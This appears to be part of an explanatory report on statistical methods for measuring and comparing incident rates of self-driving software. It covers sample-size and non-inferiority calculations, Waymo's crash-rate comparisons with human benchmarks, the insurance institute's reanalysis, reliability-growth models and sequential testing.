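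Compared with the exact test, the formula overstates the data needed to show a large reduction. For a 90% cut, the formula gives 16.3 expected baseline incidents for 80% power, but the exact test reaches 80% power with 11 and has 95% power with 16.3. The error in Cundill and Alexander's simulations was in the same direction, but slight. So the table's last row overstates the required exposure by about 50%, while the row for halving is close to correct.

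### How well is the benchmark known?

In the first section's example, a study of 20 million miles had 27% power to detect that a known rate of 0.5 incidents per million miles had halved. If the old rate is also an estimate from 20 million miles, the power falls to 18%. Reaching 80% power would take 98 million miles with each version.

If the benchmark rate is known exactly rather than estimated from equal exposure, the new policy needs only 1/(1 + r) times as much exposure, where r is the true rate ratio. This saves 44% for a 20% reduction and a third for a halving, but only 9% for a 90% reduction, because then nearly all the uncertainty comes from the new policy's few incidents. At the human death rate, the 355 incidents in the table above would take 33 billion miles, compared with RAND's 11 billion. Much of the gap comes from estimating the benchmark from equal exposure, which multiplies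 the distance by 2.25. A two-sided test multiplies it by another 1.27.

Chance hardly affects the US death rate, because with 32,719 deaths the relative standard error is about half a percent. The human benchmark has other errors, though. Kalra and Paddock cite a study suggesting that a quarter of injuries and 60% of crashes go unreported. Correcting for this raises the human injury rate from 77 to 103 per 100 million miles. A car with 80 injuries per 100 million miles would therefore look slightly worse than human drivers against the reported rate but 22% better against the corrected one, and driving it more miles would not show which comparison is right.

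The human benchmark also changes over time. The US death rate was 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994. A car with a death rate 30% lower than that would still have been more dangerous than the average human-driven car in 2013.

### Overlapping intervals and "no significant difference"

Two rates can differ significantly even when their confidence intervals overlap, so the common practice of checking for overlap can miss a reduction. Suppose the old version of a policy has 40 incidents in 50 million miles and the new one has 22 in the same distance. The old rate is 0.80 per million miles (95% interval 0.57 to 1.09), and the new rate is 0.44 (0.28 to 0.67). These intervals overlap, but the reduction is significant at the 5% level. Under the exact test, a difference at least this large would occur about 3% of the time if the true rates were equal. The rate ratio is 0.55, with a 95% interval from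 roughly 0.33 to 0.93.

The intervals don't overlap only if the estimated rates differ by more than 1.96 times the *sum* of their standard errors. The right threshold is 1.96 times the square root of the sum of their squares, which is smaller because the two estimates are unlikely to both be far off in opposite directions. If the standard errors are equal, the overlap rule requires a difference 41% larger than necessary. Intervals that don't overlap are therefore enough to show that the rates differ, but if they overlap, the difference may still be statistically significant, and the developer should calculate an interval for the ratio.

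A more dangerous mistake is to treat "no significant difference" as evidence that a new version is as safe as the old one. If the old version has 10 incidents and the new one has 12 over the same exposure, the difference is far from significant. But the 95% interval for the rate ratio runs from about 0.5 to about 3, so the new version's incident rate could be half the old rate or three times as high. If the new version had twice the old rate, a study of this size would fail to detect the increase more than half the time. With five incidents or fewer in total, no difference can be significant. A company that wanted to report no significant increase could get that result by testing very little.

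A *non-inferiority test* addresses the question properly, because the developer decides beforehand how much worse the new version can acceptably be and then has to show that the rate ratio is below that margin. *Online-Mediated HIV Pre-exposure Prophylaxis Care and Reduced Monitoring Frequency*, a medical trial protocol, sets the margin at 1.8. The researchers can call the new form of care non-inferior only if they reject the hypothesis that its event rate is at least 1.8 times the rate under usual care.

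The number of incidents needed depends largely on the margin. If two policies have the same true rate, ruling out a ratio of 1.8 with 80% power takes about 45 incidents from each, and ruling out 1.1 takes about 1,730. These figures come from the sample-size formula, with the log ratio measured from the margin instead of zero. In simulations of a similar formula for clustered counts, *Sample size for comparing negative binomial rates in noninferiority and equivalence trials (2017)* found power within 1% of its target in nearly all cases.

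Kalra and Paddock point out that a non-inferiority test could reduce the miles of driving needed if people expect self-driving cars to be better than human drivers but would accept slightly worse ones. For a new version that is truly 20% safer, showing that it is at most 10% more dangerous takes about 174 expected baseline incidents, half as many as it takes to show a reduction. But the conclusion is weaker, because it allows for a small increase in the rate.

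### Looking for a larger effect

A developer can reduce the data needed to detect an improvement by counting only the type of incident that an update affects. Suppose an update to a robotaxi halves its crashes at intersections, which make up 40% of all its crashes. The total then falls by 20%, which takes about 355 baseline crashes to detect. If the developer counts only crashes at intersections, the count falls by half, which takes only 49 baseline intersection crashes to detect. Those 49 occur among about 122 crashes of all types, so this test takes about a third as much driving.

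The developer has to choose the crash type before seeing the results, because with many types to choose from, one will probably show a large reduction by chance. The narrower test also can't rule out an increase in other types of crash. If the update makes the car brake more abruptly, rear-end crashes could increase by as much as intersection crashes fall.

When the effect is very large, a benchmark based on relatively little data is enough to show it. In the first section's example of airbag crashes, Waymo's rate was 71% below the human benchmark. The company calculates that this difference would still be statistically significant if the benchmark came from only 10 million miles of human driving.

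### Running both versions on the same scenarios

With a simulator or a set of test tasks, the developer can run the old and new versions on the same scenarios. Scenarios that both versions pass or both fail don't show which one is safer, so the comparison depends only on those where one fails and the other passes. If the versions are equally safe, each of these scenarios is as likely to favor one as the other, and the coin-toss calculation applies again. Statisticians call this McNemar's test.

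Suppose that in 20,000 scenarios the old version fails 20 times and the new one 10 times. If each version ran on different scenarios, the exact test would give a probability of 9.9%, which is not significant. If both ran on the same scenarios, the result depends on how many failures they share. If the new version fails only in scenarios where the old one also failed, it has fixed ten failures and caused none. The probability of ten heads in a row, doubled, is 0.2%, which is strong evidence of a reduction. But if the versions share only two failures, the new one has fixed 18 and caused 8, and the probability is about 7.6%.

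The gain from pairing therefore depends on how much the two versions' failures overlap. If the new version fixes half of the old failures and causes no new ones, a paired test needs about 16 expected baseline failures for 80% power, compared with 49 when the versions are tested on separate scenarios. If the failures don't overlap at all, pairing gives almost no benefit. A language-model agent can also succeed at a task on one run and fail at it on another, which reduces the benefit of pairing.

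Paired comparisons need scenarios in which either version could fail. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes of human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the conflict, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. This shows that it could have prevented many deaths. But the set includes no drives that a human completed safely and the software might not have, so it cannot show how much the overall rate would fall.

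### Counting more frequent events

Soon after the RAND study appeared, Bishop (2016) suggested counting crashes instead of deaths. He argued in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, that seat belts and airbags stop many crashes from becoming fatal and that driverless cars will still have them. From RAND's graph, he estimated that a million miles would be enough, or 100 cars driving 10,000 miles each. Thomas (2016) replied that the cars would also have to drive in the same range of conditions as the human drivers, and encounter each condition as often.

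Bishop's bound of a million miles applies to cars that never crash, but Google's fleet had already had 11 crashes in 1.3 million miles, seven of them too minor for the state to require a report. Showing a 20% reduction in reported crashes takes 65 million miles. This is 1/174 of the distance needed to show the same reduction in deaths, because human drivers have 174 reported crashes for every death.

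Crashes can stand in for deaths only if the two fall together. If a policy has 20% fewer crashes than human drivers but each crash is 25% more likely to kill someone, it causes just as many deaths. The 65 million miles are too few to test for this, since even human drivers average fewer than one death over that distance.

The ratio may not stay the same when software replaces a human driver. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data (2020)* covers 6.1 million miles with trained operators on board. In that distance the cars had no collisions, real or simulated, in which a single vehicle left the road, hit a fixed object or rolled over. Such crashes account for 27% of US road deaths. A policy that avoids them probably has fewer deaths per crash than human drivers do. If a policy instead avoided mainly scrapes in parking lots, its remaining crashes would be deadlier on average.

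Events closer in severity to a death are a more reliable substitute but take longer to collect. A serious-injury count should include deaths, as Waymo's does, because otherwise a policy that turned serious injuries into deaths would appear to improve. Developers of coding agents face the same choice. They could count blocked attempts to delete files, which are likely to outnumber lost databases, but a new version might make fewer such attempts and still be just as likely to delete a database when no permission check blocks it.

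Developers can sometimes measure the link between the frequent event and the serious one. *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (Vaicenavicius, Wiklund and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a car that has to brake for objects lying on a straight road. Its collision rate is the number of objects per kilometer times the probability of hitting each one. The target is less than one collision in 100,000 kilometers. The car meets it if there is less than one object per 100 kilometers and the probability of failing to detect an object in time is below 1 in 1,000. If the developer shows each of these with 97.5% confidence, the chances of error add up to 5%, so the developer can be at least 95% confident that the car meets the target.

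A direct test would take 300,000 kilometers without a collision. Showing the detection rate takes about 3,700 objects without a miss. Meeting that many on the road would take at least 370,000 kilometers, more than the direct test. The method saves driving only if the developer puts the objects on a test track, and the result then holds only if those objects are as hard to detect as the ones on real roads.

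## What do the crash records of robotaxis show?

Robotaxi fleets have the best-documented incident rates of any learned policy in public use. Their operators must report crashes to the US government, and human drivers on the same streets provide a benchmark. One operator, Waymo, also publishes its mileage, which comprises 271.3 million driverless miles in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo reports that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death.

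### The counts behind the percentages

Waymo's web page gives the difference between the expected and actual number of crashes, both as a count and as a percentage of the expected number. For crashes with any injury, the difference is 841, a reduction of 82.12%. The expected number is therefore 841 / 0.8212, or 1,024, and the actual number is 183. The first section's figure of about 182 came from a rounded rate. The same calculation gives the other rows of this table.

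| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected at the human rate | Waymo rate per million miles (95% interval) | Human rate | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 0.67 (0.58 to 0.78) | 3.77 | 82% (79% to 85%) |
| Airbag in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 0.29 (0.23 to 0.37) | 1.61 | 82% (77% to 85%) |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 0.01 (0.002 to 0.03) | 0.21 | 95% (85% to 99%) |

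The intervals come from the exact Poisson method and treat the human rate as known, because it is based on billions of miles of driving. The estimate of Waymo's serious crash rate is imprecise, but even the top of its interval is 85% below the human rate, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

Crash counts from a single city can be too small to support any conclusion. Waymo's page shows a 100% reduction in serious crashes in Atlanta, where its cars had none in 8.6 million miles. Human drivers would have had about 1.9 over that distance, so a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have a 15% chance of having no serious crashes.

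The reduction also differs by type of crash. Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 expected for human drivers, and 2 single-vehicle crashes, compared with 72. The reduction was smaller for rear-end crashes, at 48% per mile (88 compared with 169). These make up 48% of Waymo's injury crashes but only 17% of the expected human ones, so a reader who saw only the crash reports might think that Waymo's cars were unusually prone to them. *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, an October 2026 study, compares the mix of crash types across all companies that file federal reports, and acknowledges that this method needs no mileage data but cannot measure crash rates.

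An earlier Waymo study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), covered 56.7 million miles and divided crashes into eleven types. It found no type in which Waymo had significantly more crashes than human drivers. For the reasons in the previous section, this is weak evidence that there was no increase in the rarer types.

### How Waymo makes the comparison

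Waymo takes its crash data from the reports that companies must file with NHTSA. It counts crashes regardless of fault, but only if there was contact with the Waymo car and the car was not legally parked. Police databases do not count untouched or parked cars as crashed vehicles, so counting them only for Waymo would make it look worse compared with human drivers. An injury to anyone in the crash counts, including pedestrians and people in other cars. For serious injuries, Waymo requests the police report, because the figures for human drivers use the injury grades that police officers assign.

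The human figures come from police records and official mileage for the same counties. *Benchmarks for Retrospective Automated Driving System Crash Rate Analysis* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2023) sets out the original benchmarks, which cover passenger vehicles on roads other than freeways. Waymo then adjusts the injury benchmark in two ways, both of which raise it.

One adjustment accounts for injury crashes missing from police records, which NHTSA estimates are 32% of the total. It divides the recorded rate by 0.68, which raises it by 47%. The 32% is a national estimate, and Waymo acknowledges that the share may differ between cities. The benchmarks for airbag and serious crashes do not include this adjustment.

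The other adjustment is for where the cars drive. Robotaxis often take passengers downtown, where crashes are more frequent. In *Dynamic Benchmarks*, Chen, Scanlon and colleagues developed a method to account for this, which weights each part of a city in the human benchmark by its share of the robotaxis' miles.

Suppose human drivers have 8 crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs, and do 10% of their driving downtown. Their average is 2.6. If robotaxis do half their driving downtown, the right benchmark for them is 5. A robotaxi fleet with 4 crashes per million miles would have a crash rate 54% above the human average but 20% below the right benchmark. Waymo (2025) reports in its release notes that adjusting for where its robotaxis drove in 2024 raised the injury benchmark by 29%, from 2.97 to 3.84 per million miles.

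Most of the reduction remains without these adjustments. If police records already included every human injury crash, the expected number would be 696 instead of 1,024, and Waymo's reduction would be 74%. If the location adjustment still adds 29% to the expected number, removing it too would leave a reduction of 66%.

Crash rates are generally higher late at night, but Waymo does not adjust for the time of day because the official mileage figures are annual averages.

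### Counting crashed vehicles

Waymo counts crashed vehicles for both its own fleet and human drivers, for the reason given in the first section. Mixing units can reverse a result. Suppose human drivers have 1 crash and 1.8 crashed vehicles per million miles, and a robotaxi fleet has 1.4 crashed vehicles over the same distance. The fleet's rate of crashed vehicles is 22% lower than the human rate, but it would look 40% higher if it were compared with the human rate of crashes.

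Counting injured people instead would make the injury rate per fleet mile fall as the fleet grew, even if the cars drove no better. The cars in a larger fleet crash into each other more often, and each of those crashes involves two of the fleet's cars but injures the same number of people as a crash involving only one.

Mismatched definitions can have even larger effects than mismatched units. A 2024 paper by Cummings concluded that Waymo's cars crashed four times as often as human drivers. It compared Waymo crashes with any damage in San Francisco (16.5 per million miles) with police-reported human crashes nationwide (about 4.1 per million miles). *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2023) used police-reported crashes in San Francisco for both. On that measure, Waymo had 1.7 crashes per million miles and human drivers had 5.86.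 Waymo's rate was 71% lower, although it was based on only three crashes.

Minor crashes are hard to compare fairly because nobody knows how often human drivers have them. Police records for San Francisco, corrected for unreported crashes, give 10.5 crashes per million miles. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) reports 15.5 for Uber drivers there in 2020. A study that fitted ride-hail cars with sensors found 64.9. Kusano and colleagues found that Waymo had either 57% more minor crashes than human drivers or 70% fewer, depending on the benchmark.

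Waymo stopped making this comparison with human drivers after June 2025, when NHTSA's reporting rules changed. Companies now have to report a crash that injures nobody and causes less than $1,000 of damage only if the robotaxi struck something or no other vehicle was involved. No data on human drivers' crashes follow the same rule.

### The insurance institute's count

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety removed from the robotaxi count any crashes that an ordinary driver would not have reported, instead of adding unreported crashes to the human count. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, began with 1,692 federal records from July 2021 to December 2024 and had 977 incidents after removing duplicates. They excluded about a quarter of these, for example because a human was driving, and read the written account of each of the others. They then applied the reasonable-person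 test from the first section, imagining a car with no expensive sensors and no company name on its side.

Waymo had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, or 1.28 per million, compared with 4.06 per million for human drivers. That is a reduction of 68%, with an interval from 60% to 75%. The results vary widely by city.

| City | Waymo miles | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate per million miles | Human rate | Difference |
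|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 million | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% |
| San Francisco | 16.0 million | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 million | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% |
| Austin | 0.6 million | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | +4% |

The increase in Austin (4% in the IIHS announcement, 3% in the paper) comes from two crashes, compared with 1.9 expected for human drivers. The data are compatible with anything from an 87% reduction to almost four times the human rate. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles in Austin and reports 84% fewer injury crashes there, or about 11 crashes compared with 68 expected.

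The small reduction in San Francisco depends heavily on the human benchmark. The institute's human rate of 2.40 covers the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Kusano and colleagues used 5.86 for San Francisco County, where Waymo mostly drove. Waymo's rate, based on the same 25 crashes, is 35% below the institute's benchmark and 73% below the county benchmark.

The institute's overall reduction of 68% is smaller than Waymo's 82% mainly because it includes crashes that injured nobody, which were 43 of the 64 it counted. For injury crashes alone, Teoh and colleagues found 0.28 per million miles for Waymo and 1.49 for human drivers. That is a reduction of 81%, almost the same as Waymo's result, although they did not use the 32% correction. The 81% figure leaves out seven Waymo crashes in which it was unclear whether anyone was hurt. If all seven caused injuries and none of the unclear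 human crashes did, the reduction would be about 72%.

The weakness of the institute's method is that its result depends heavily on a judgment about which crashes to count. Teoh and colleagues rated 25 of Waymo's driverless crashes as reportable, 39 as "maybe" and 308 as too minor, and they counted the first two groups. Counting only the 25 would have put Waymo's crash rate 88% below the human rate, while counting all 372 would have put it 83% above. The second comparison would be unfair, because human drivers rarely report contacts as minor as the 308.

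As a check, they looked at how often the reports mentioned the police, which was 68% for reportable crashes, 42% for "maybe" and 16% for the rest. From this they suggest that their count is more likely to be too high than too low. But across all companies, these percentages imply about 180 crashes with police involvement, more than the 159 they counted. Raising Waymo's count in proportion would shrink its 68% reduction to about 64%, so the conclusion would hold.

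### How many miles would fatal crashes take?

Waymo does not yet report fatal crashes separately, but a published benchmark makes it possible to calculate how far its cars would have to drive for a significant result. Kusano and colleagues give a national rate of 22.3 vehicles in fatal crashes per billion miles on roads other than freeways. The institute's data for its four cities give almost the same rate, 22 per billion miles (4,895 vehicles in 222 billion miles). Both rates are about twice the death rate in the RAND study, partly because they count every vehicle in a fatal crash.

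At the national benchmark rate, human drivers would have had about six fatal crashes over Waymo's 271.3 million miles. Waymo can have had at most three, because its count of three serious crashes includes any fatal ones (unless a police report is still pending). The reduction would already be statistically significant, but only if at most one of those three crashes was fatal.

How much further Waymo has to drive depends on how much safer its cars really are. This table gives the distance at which an exact two-sided test would have at least 80% power.

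| True reduction in fatal crashes | Miles needed | Most fatal crashes Waymo could have |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 250 million | 1 |
| 80% | 324 million | 2 |
| 50% | 1.1 billion | 15 |
| 20% | 8 billion | 153 |

The fleet had driven 170.7 million miles by the end of 2025, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), so it added about 100 million in six months. At that pace, it could reach 324 million miles before the end of 2026 and 1.1 billion in about four years, but 8 billion would take almost 40 years.

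One fatal crash early in a fleet's history would be little evidence of the fleet's fatal crash rate. Kusano and colleagues give the example of one fatal crash in 10 million miles. The estimated rate is 100 per billion miles, more than four times the benchmark, but the interval runs from 3 to 557 per billion miles.

These calculations use a national average, but the result for a particular city needs a local benchmark. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues have since produced fatal-crash benchmarks for the 50 most populous US urban areas in *High-resolution urban fatal crash rate benchmarks for automated driving system assessment*.

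### Can a company measure its own safety?

Waymo employees developed the benchmarks and wrote the papers behind the comparison. The company also classifies its own crashes. The main papers have been through journal peer review, but reviewers don't normally check every crash record.

Outsiders can check much of this because Waymo publishes a list of its crashes with their federal report numbers. In October 2024, Waymo revised its data partly in response to two outsiders, Tim Lee and Edouard Hesse. Among other changes, it began to count injuries of unknown severity, which moved four earlier crashes into the injury category.

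The institute's study is stronger evidence because its researchers classified the crashes themselves. It is not fully independent of Waymo, since Teoh and Kidd helped Waymo researchers write a checklist of good practice for such studies, and the institute had to use Waymo's own mileage, the only figures available. But Waymo's injury rate would equal the human rate only if the company had overstated its mileage by a factor of 5.6.

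Companies could also omit details from their crash reports. In 2023, a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path, and NHTSA later found that Cruise had not fully reported the crash. Small omissions would be hard to detect in Waymo's data too, but hundreds of missing injury crashes would be much harder to hide, because the injured people, other drivers and insurers would know about them.

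### Which human drivers?

The human benchmark includes drunk, distracted and reckless drivers, as well as old cars without modern safety features. This is the right comparison for judging whether replacing average human driving with Waymo's would reduce crashes, but it does not show whether Waymo drives better than a sober, attentive person in a new car.

Insurance data partly answer the second question. A study by Waymo and the reinsurance company Swiss Re compared liability claims over 25.3 million miles. Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers overall, and 86% and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models. So newer human-driven cars had about 14% fewer property-damage claims and 20% fewer injury claims than the average human-driven car, a difference that explains only a small part of Waymo's advantage. Unlike Waymo's crash counts, liability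 claims depend on who was at fault.

Nobody has suitable mileage data for sober, attentive drivers. If they had half as many injury crashes per mile as the average driver, Waymo's rate would be 64% lower than theirs, compared with 82% lower than the average driver's. Waymo would lose its advantage only if their rate were less than about a fifth of the average.

Professional drivers are another possible comparison group, but the evidence is limited. In Chen and Shladover's study, Waymo had 14.1 crashes of any kind per million miles, only 9% fewer than the Uber drivers. Waymo's rate came from about 14 crashes in less than a million miles. It is also unclear how serious a crash had to be before the Uber drivers were required to report it.

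### Empty cars

Robotaxis often drive empty, for example on the way to a passenger. Fewer people can be hurt when an empty car crashes, which lowers the injury rate even if the software drives no better. Of the 64 Waymo crashes in the institute's study, 31 involved an empty Waymo. Six of those 31 caused an injury or possible injury, compared with 15 of the 33 crashes with people inside.

If the empty cars had caused injuries as often as the occupied ones, the number of injury crashes would have been about 39% higher. The same increase in Waymo's latest data would change the reduction in injury crashes from 82% to 75%. Waymo also points out that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and that the reduction in crashes where an airbag deploys is about as large.

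A related objection is that miles driven without passengers make the crash rate per mile look lower. If half of Waymo's miles were empty, it would have about 1.35 injury crashes per million miles with a passenger, still 64% below the human rate.

Empty driving adds traffic, and Waymo claims on its page that total crashes would increase only if robotaxis raised the amount of driving by more than 80%. The 80% figure understates Waymo's case, because at 18% of the human crash rate, robotaxis would have to drive 5.6 miles for every human mile they replaced before injury crashes increased.

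### Freeways and hazards that are not crashes

Waymo's comparison excludes freeways from both its own data and the human data. This keeps the comparison fair, but the 82% reduction applies only to other roads. The gap is significant because 22% of police-reported human crashes in the institute's data happened on freeways. Waymo says it has driven too few freeway miles to report a separate result for them. *From Stoplights to On-Ramps*, by Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues, already provides the human benchmarks for that comparison.

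The crash rates leave out dangerous driving that doesn't cause a crash. For example, a car that enters a construction zone and hits nothing isn't counted, even if workers have to jump out of the way. In June 2026, Waymo recalled its software because its cars could drive into construction zones on freeways. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), all its driverless cars had new software by June 29.

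The rates also omit some crashes that a robotaxi may have helped to cause. Kusano and colleagues describe a case in which a Waymo car stopped near an intersection for a fire engine. The fire engine allegedly hit another vehicle while steering around the Waymo car. Waymo had to report the incident to NHTSA but left it out of the comparison because nothing touched the Waymo car. The human data leave out such cases too, but if robotaxis stop in awkward places more often than human drivers do, the comparison will miss part of the harm.

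These hazards need their own definitions and counts per mile. A human benchmark would be hard to find, because nobody records how often human drivers enter construction zones or block fire engines. Kusano and colleagues accept that a crash rate below the human average does not by itself show that a robotaxi is acceptably safe.

### Fleets that do not publish their mileage

As with Zoox, nobody outside Tesla can calculate a crash rate for its robotaxis, because only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, according to IIHS.

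Tesla publishes crash rates for the driver-assistance software in its customers' cars. *A Note on Tesla's Revised Safety Report Crash Rates* (2023) points out that researchers have no independent or government rates to use instead. Tesla's figures describe software that a human driver constantly supervises, so they are not evidence about driverless cars.

Cruise's record shows why public mileage matters. Chen and Shladover used the mileage Cruise had reported to a California regulator to calculate that its driverless cars had about 60 crashes of any kind per million miles in San Francisco, about four times the rate of Waymo's cars or the Uber drivers. Cruise itself had reported 65% fewer crashes than human ride-hail drivers over its first million driverless miles. It took its human crash rate from the study of cars with sensors, which found by far the highest rate of the three.

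A small fleet could get a useful result without driving hundreds of millions of miles. If its cars were as safe as Waymo's and drove in similar places, about 1.9 million miles, which Waymo drives in a few days, would give it more than an 80% chance of showing that it had fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

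## How is a rate tracked while the policy keeps changing?

Developers may update a policy several times in the months it takes to collect enough incidents for a reliable comparison. Waymo's fleet drove about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026. If, hypothetically, the company released new software every month, each version would drive about 17 million miles. At the fleet's overall rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, each version would have about 11 injury crashes, and only about one version in six would have a crash with a serious injury or death. By the formula for fixed samples, showing that a new version had halved the injury crash rate would take 73 million miles with each of the two versions, or more than four months of driving per version.

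### Pooling, restarting and discounting

Waymo pools the miles and crashes of all its software versions. It reasons that splitting the miles by version would reduce statistical power, and that recent software accounts for a large share of the total because the fleet has grown. About 37% of the miles date from the first half of 2026. Waymo also points out that studies of automatic emergency braking often pool systems from several manufacturers.

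A pooled rate is an average over versions, weighted by miles. It suits Waymo's question of whether its service has reduced crashes. Applying it to the current software also requires assuming that the latest version is about as safe as the average one, and the pooled rate is a poor check on that assumption. If the version that drove the last 17 million miles had twice the usual rate of injury crashes, it would add about 11 crashes to the total of 183. The pooled rate would rise by 6%, well within its margin of error of about 15%. Waymo judges new releases with a separate set of tests before deployment.

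Restarting the count with each version avoids this assumption but discards all earlier data. The rule of three requires 275 million miles without a death. With monthly releases, a fleet of Waymo's size could never reach that total, because the count would return to zero every 17 million miles.

Discounting is a compromise that gives old evidence some weight, but less than new evidence. Zhao and colleagues extended conservative Bayesian inference to this case in a 2020 paper. In their example, the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, which is just enough for 95% confidence that it is at least as safe as a human driver. The assessor then states how confident they are that the new version is no worse than the old one. This table shows how many miles the new version must drive without a death to support the same claim. The 95% row applies their theorem to a case they did not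 include.

| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Clean miles needed with the new version |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 95% | 73 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

Even a small doubt about the update adds many miles to the driving required. If the assessor had the same 90% confidence in the new version's design as in the old one's, assessing it from scratch would take 69 million miles. The old record therefore reduces the driving required only if the assessor is more than about 95% sure that the update did no harm. A very long clean record can even increase the requirement, because it makes it likely that the old version was exceptionally safe, and in the worst case the new version is not.

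In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) apply a similar method to a car that moves from winter to summer driving in the same city. The assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter, because adverse scenarios make up 9% of summer driving and 14% of winter driving. In their example, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios can replace only about 120 summer ones. The software stays the same throughout, and they leave software updates to future work.

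Claims about the effect of an update are probably harder to justify than claims about a change of season, because weather records can show that summer has less rain, but a retrained neural network may behave differently in situations that nobody thought to test. Whichever method the developer uses, they need a log that links every incident and every mile to a software version. Salako and Muhammad describe such a log for a car's safety monitor, which records the version and the driving conditions for each decision, though they say that recording this much may not always be practical.

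### Reliability-growth models

Engineers have another way to use the whole record, which is to treat the series of versions as one system that gradually improves. In the power-law model, the expected number of failures by time t is

M(t) = λt^β

where λ sets the scale and β describes the trend. The rate is constant if β is 1 and falls if β is below 1, as NIST's *NHPP power law* explains in the online handbook of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (with different letters). Differentiating gives the current rate, λβt^(β − 1), which is β times the average rate so far, M(t)/t.

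According to NIST's *Power law (Duane) model*, 1 − β typically lies between 0.3 and 0.6 in industrial tests where engineers fix faults as they find them. The current rate is then 40% to 70% of the pooled average. If the same were true of a robotaxi fleet, pooling would make its latest software look more dangerous than it is.

Suppose a fleet has driven 100 million miles and had five incidents, after 1, 3, 8, 20 and 45 million miles. The standard estimate of β is the number of incidents divided by the sum of ln(T/tᵢ), where T is the total distance and tᵢ the distance at each incident. Here it is 5/13.05, or 0.38. The average rate is 0.05 per million miles, but the estimated current rate is 0.019. The 95% interval for β runs from 0.12 to 0.79, so the data support an improvement, but its size is very uncertain.

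The larger problem is that the model assumes a smooth trend. One bad update can suddenly multiply the incident rate, but the fitted curve will keep falling until new incidents occur. In 2019, Zhao and colleagues fitted several growth models to 528 "disengagements" (switches from automated driving to the human test driver) of Waymo's test cars over 51 months. The models gave different forecasts, and most models were consistently too optimistic or too pessimistic. After correcting for these biases, the researchers estimated a median of about 7,000 to 8,000 miles to the next disengagement. They consider such forecasts useful for planning tests but not for deciding whether a car is safe, because that decision depends on the latest version.

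CSIAC (2013) gives similar advice for conventional systems in its software reliability handbook. If a growth model fits badly because the tests mixed different configurations, CSIAC warns against using it to assess the latest configuration or to extrapolate.

### What Waymo's disengagements show

*Approach for a reliability proof of autonomous vehicles compared to human drivers* (Jäger, Krolo and Jäger, 2025, ESREL conference) analyzes disengagements by cause for Waymo cars that entered service between April 2019 and November 2022. Disengagements that Waymo attributed to software discrepancies became more frequent at first, then fell significantly after about six months. Those due to perception, where the sensors failed to detect objects accurately, showed no such improvement. Their rate per day was almost constant after about 100 days, and their rate per mile increased once a car had driven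 more than 18,000 miles.

The power law fitted the software data poorly because a power-law rate can only rise or only fall, and the observed rate did both, so Jäger and colleagues made no forecast. They also did not know which software each car was running, so they assumed that all the cars in the software analysis had the same version and received any updates at the same time. An overall trend would have hidden the difference between the two causes, which is a good reason to analyze causes separately.

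Disengagements are a weak stand-in for incidents even when the trend is clear. Zhao and colleagues explain that some occur because a nervous driver takes over unnecessarily, while some dangerous situations produce none because neither the car nor the driver recognizes them. The driver's behavior also changes as the software improves. A driver who trusts the car may pay less attention and intervene less often, even when intervention is necessary, which would lower the disengagement rate while increasing the danger. A company under pressure to report fewer disengagements could also reduce them by telling its drivers to wait longer before taking over.

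### Why repeated checks mislead

A developer who tracks an incident rate will check it often and may want to stop as soon as the result is significant. An ordinary test has a 5% chance of a false alarm if the developer uses it once, at a sample size fixed beforehand. The chance of at least one false alarm rises to about 14% with five equally spaced checks, 19% with ten and 25% with twenty. If the checks never stop, a false alarm is eventually certain.

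In *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025) confirmed in simulations of robot tests that applying a standard fixed-sample test repeatedly as results arrive raises its false positive rate above the 5% limit. Adding more trials because the first batch was inconclusive causes the same problem. *AnyRank* (2026), a method for ranking several robot policies, therefore uses sequential tests, whose thresholds keep the false positive rate within the limit however often the developer looks at the data.

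### Wald's sequential test

The statistician Abraham Wald developed the classic sequential test. Suppose the old version of a policy has 1 incident per 100,000 episodes, and the developer wants to know whether the new version has halved that rate. The developer accepts a 5% chance of declaring a halving when the rate is unchanged and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real halving.

The test keeps a running likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the data if the rate has halved, divided by their probability if it has not changed. After k incidents in T hundred thousand episodes, the Poisson formula gives

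likelihood ratio = 0.5^k · e^(0.5T)

The ratio starts at 1. It doubles with every 139,000 episodes that pass without an incident, and each incident halves it.

Wald's upper threshold is the power divided by the chance of a false alarm, 0.80/0.05 = 16. If the ratio reaches 16, the developer concludes that the rate has halved. The lower threshold is the chance of missing a real halving divided by the chance of correctly finding no change, 0.20/0.95 = 0.21. If the ratio falls to 0.21 or below, the developer concludes that the rate has not halved. The developer keeps testing while the ratio is between the two thresholds.

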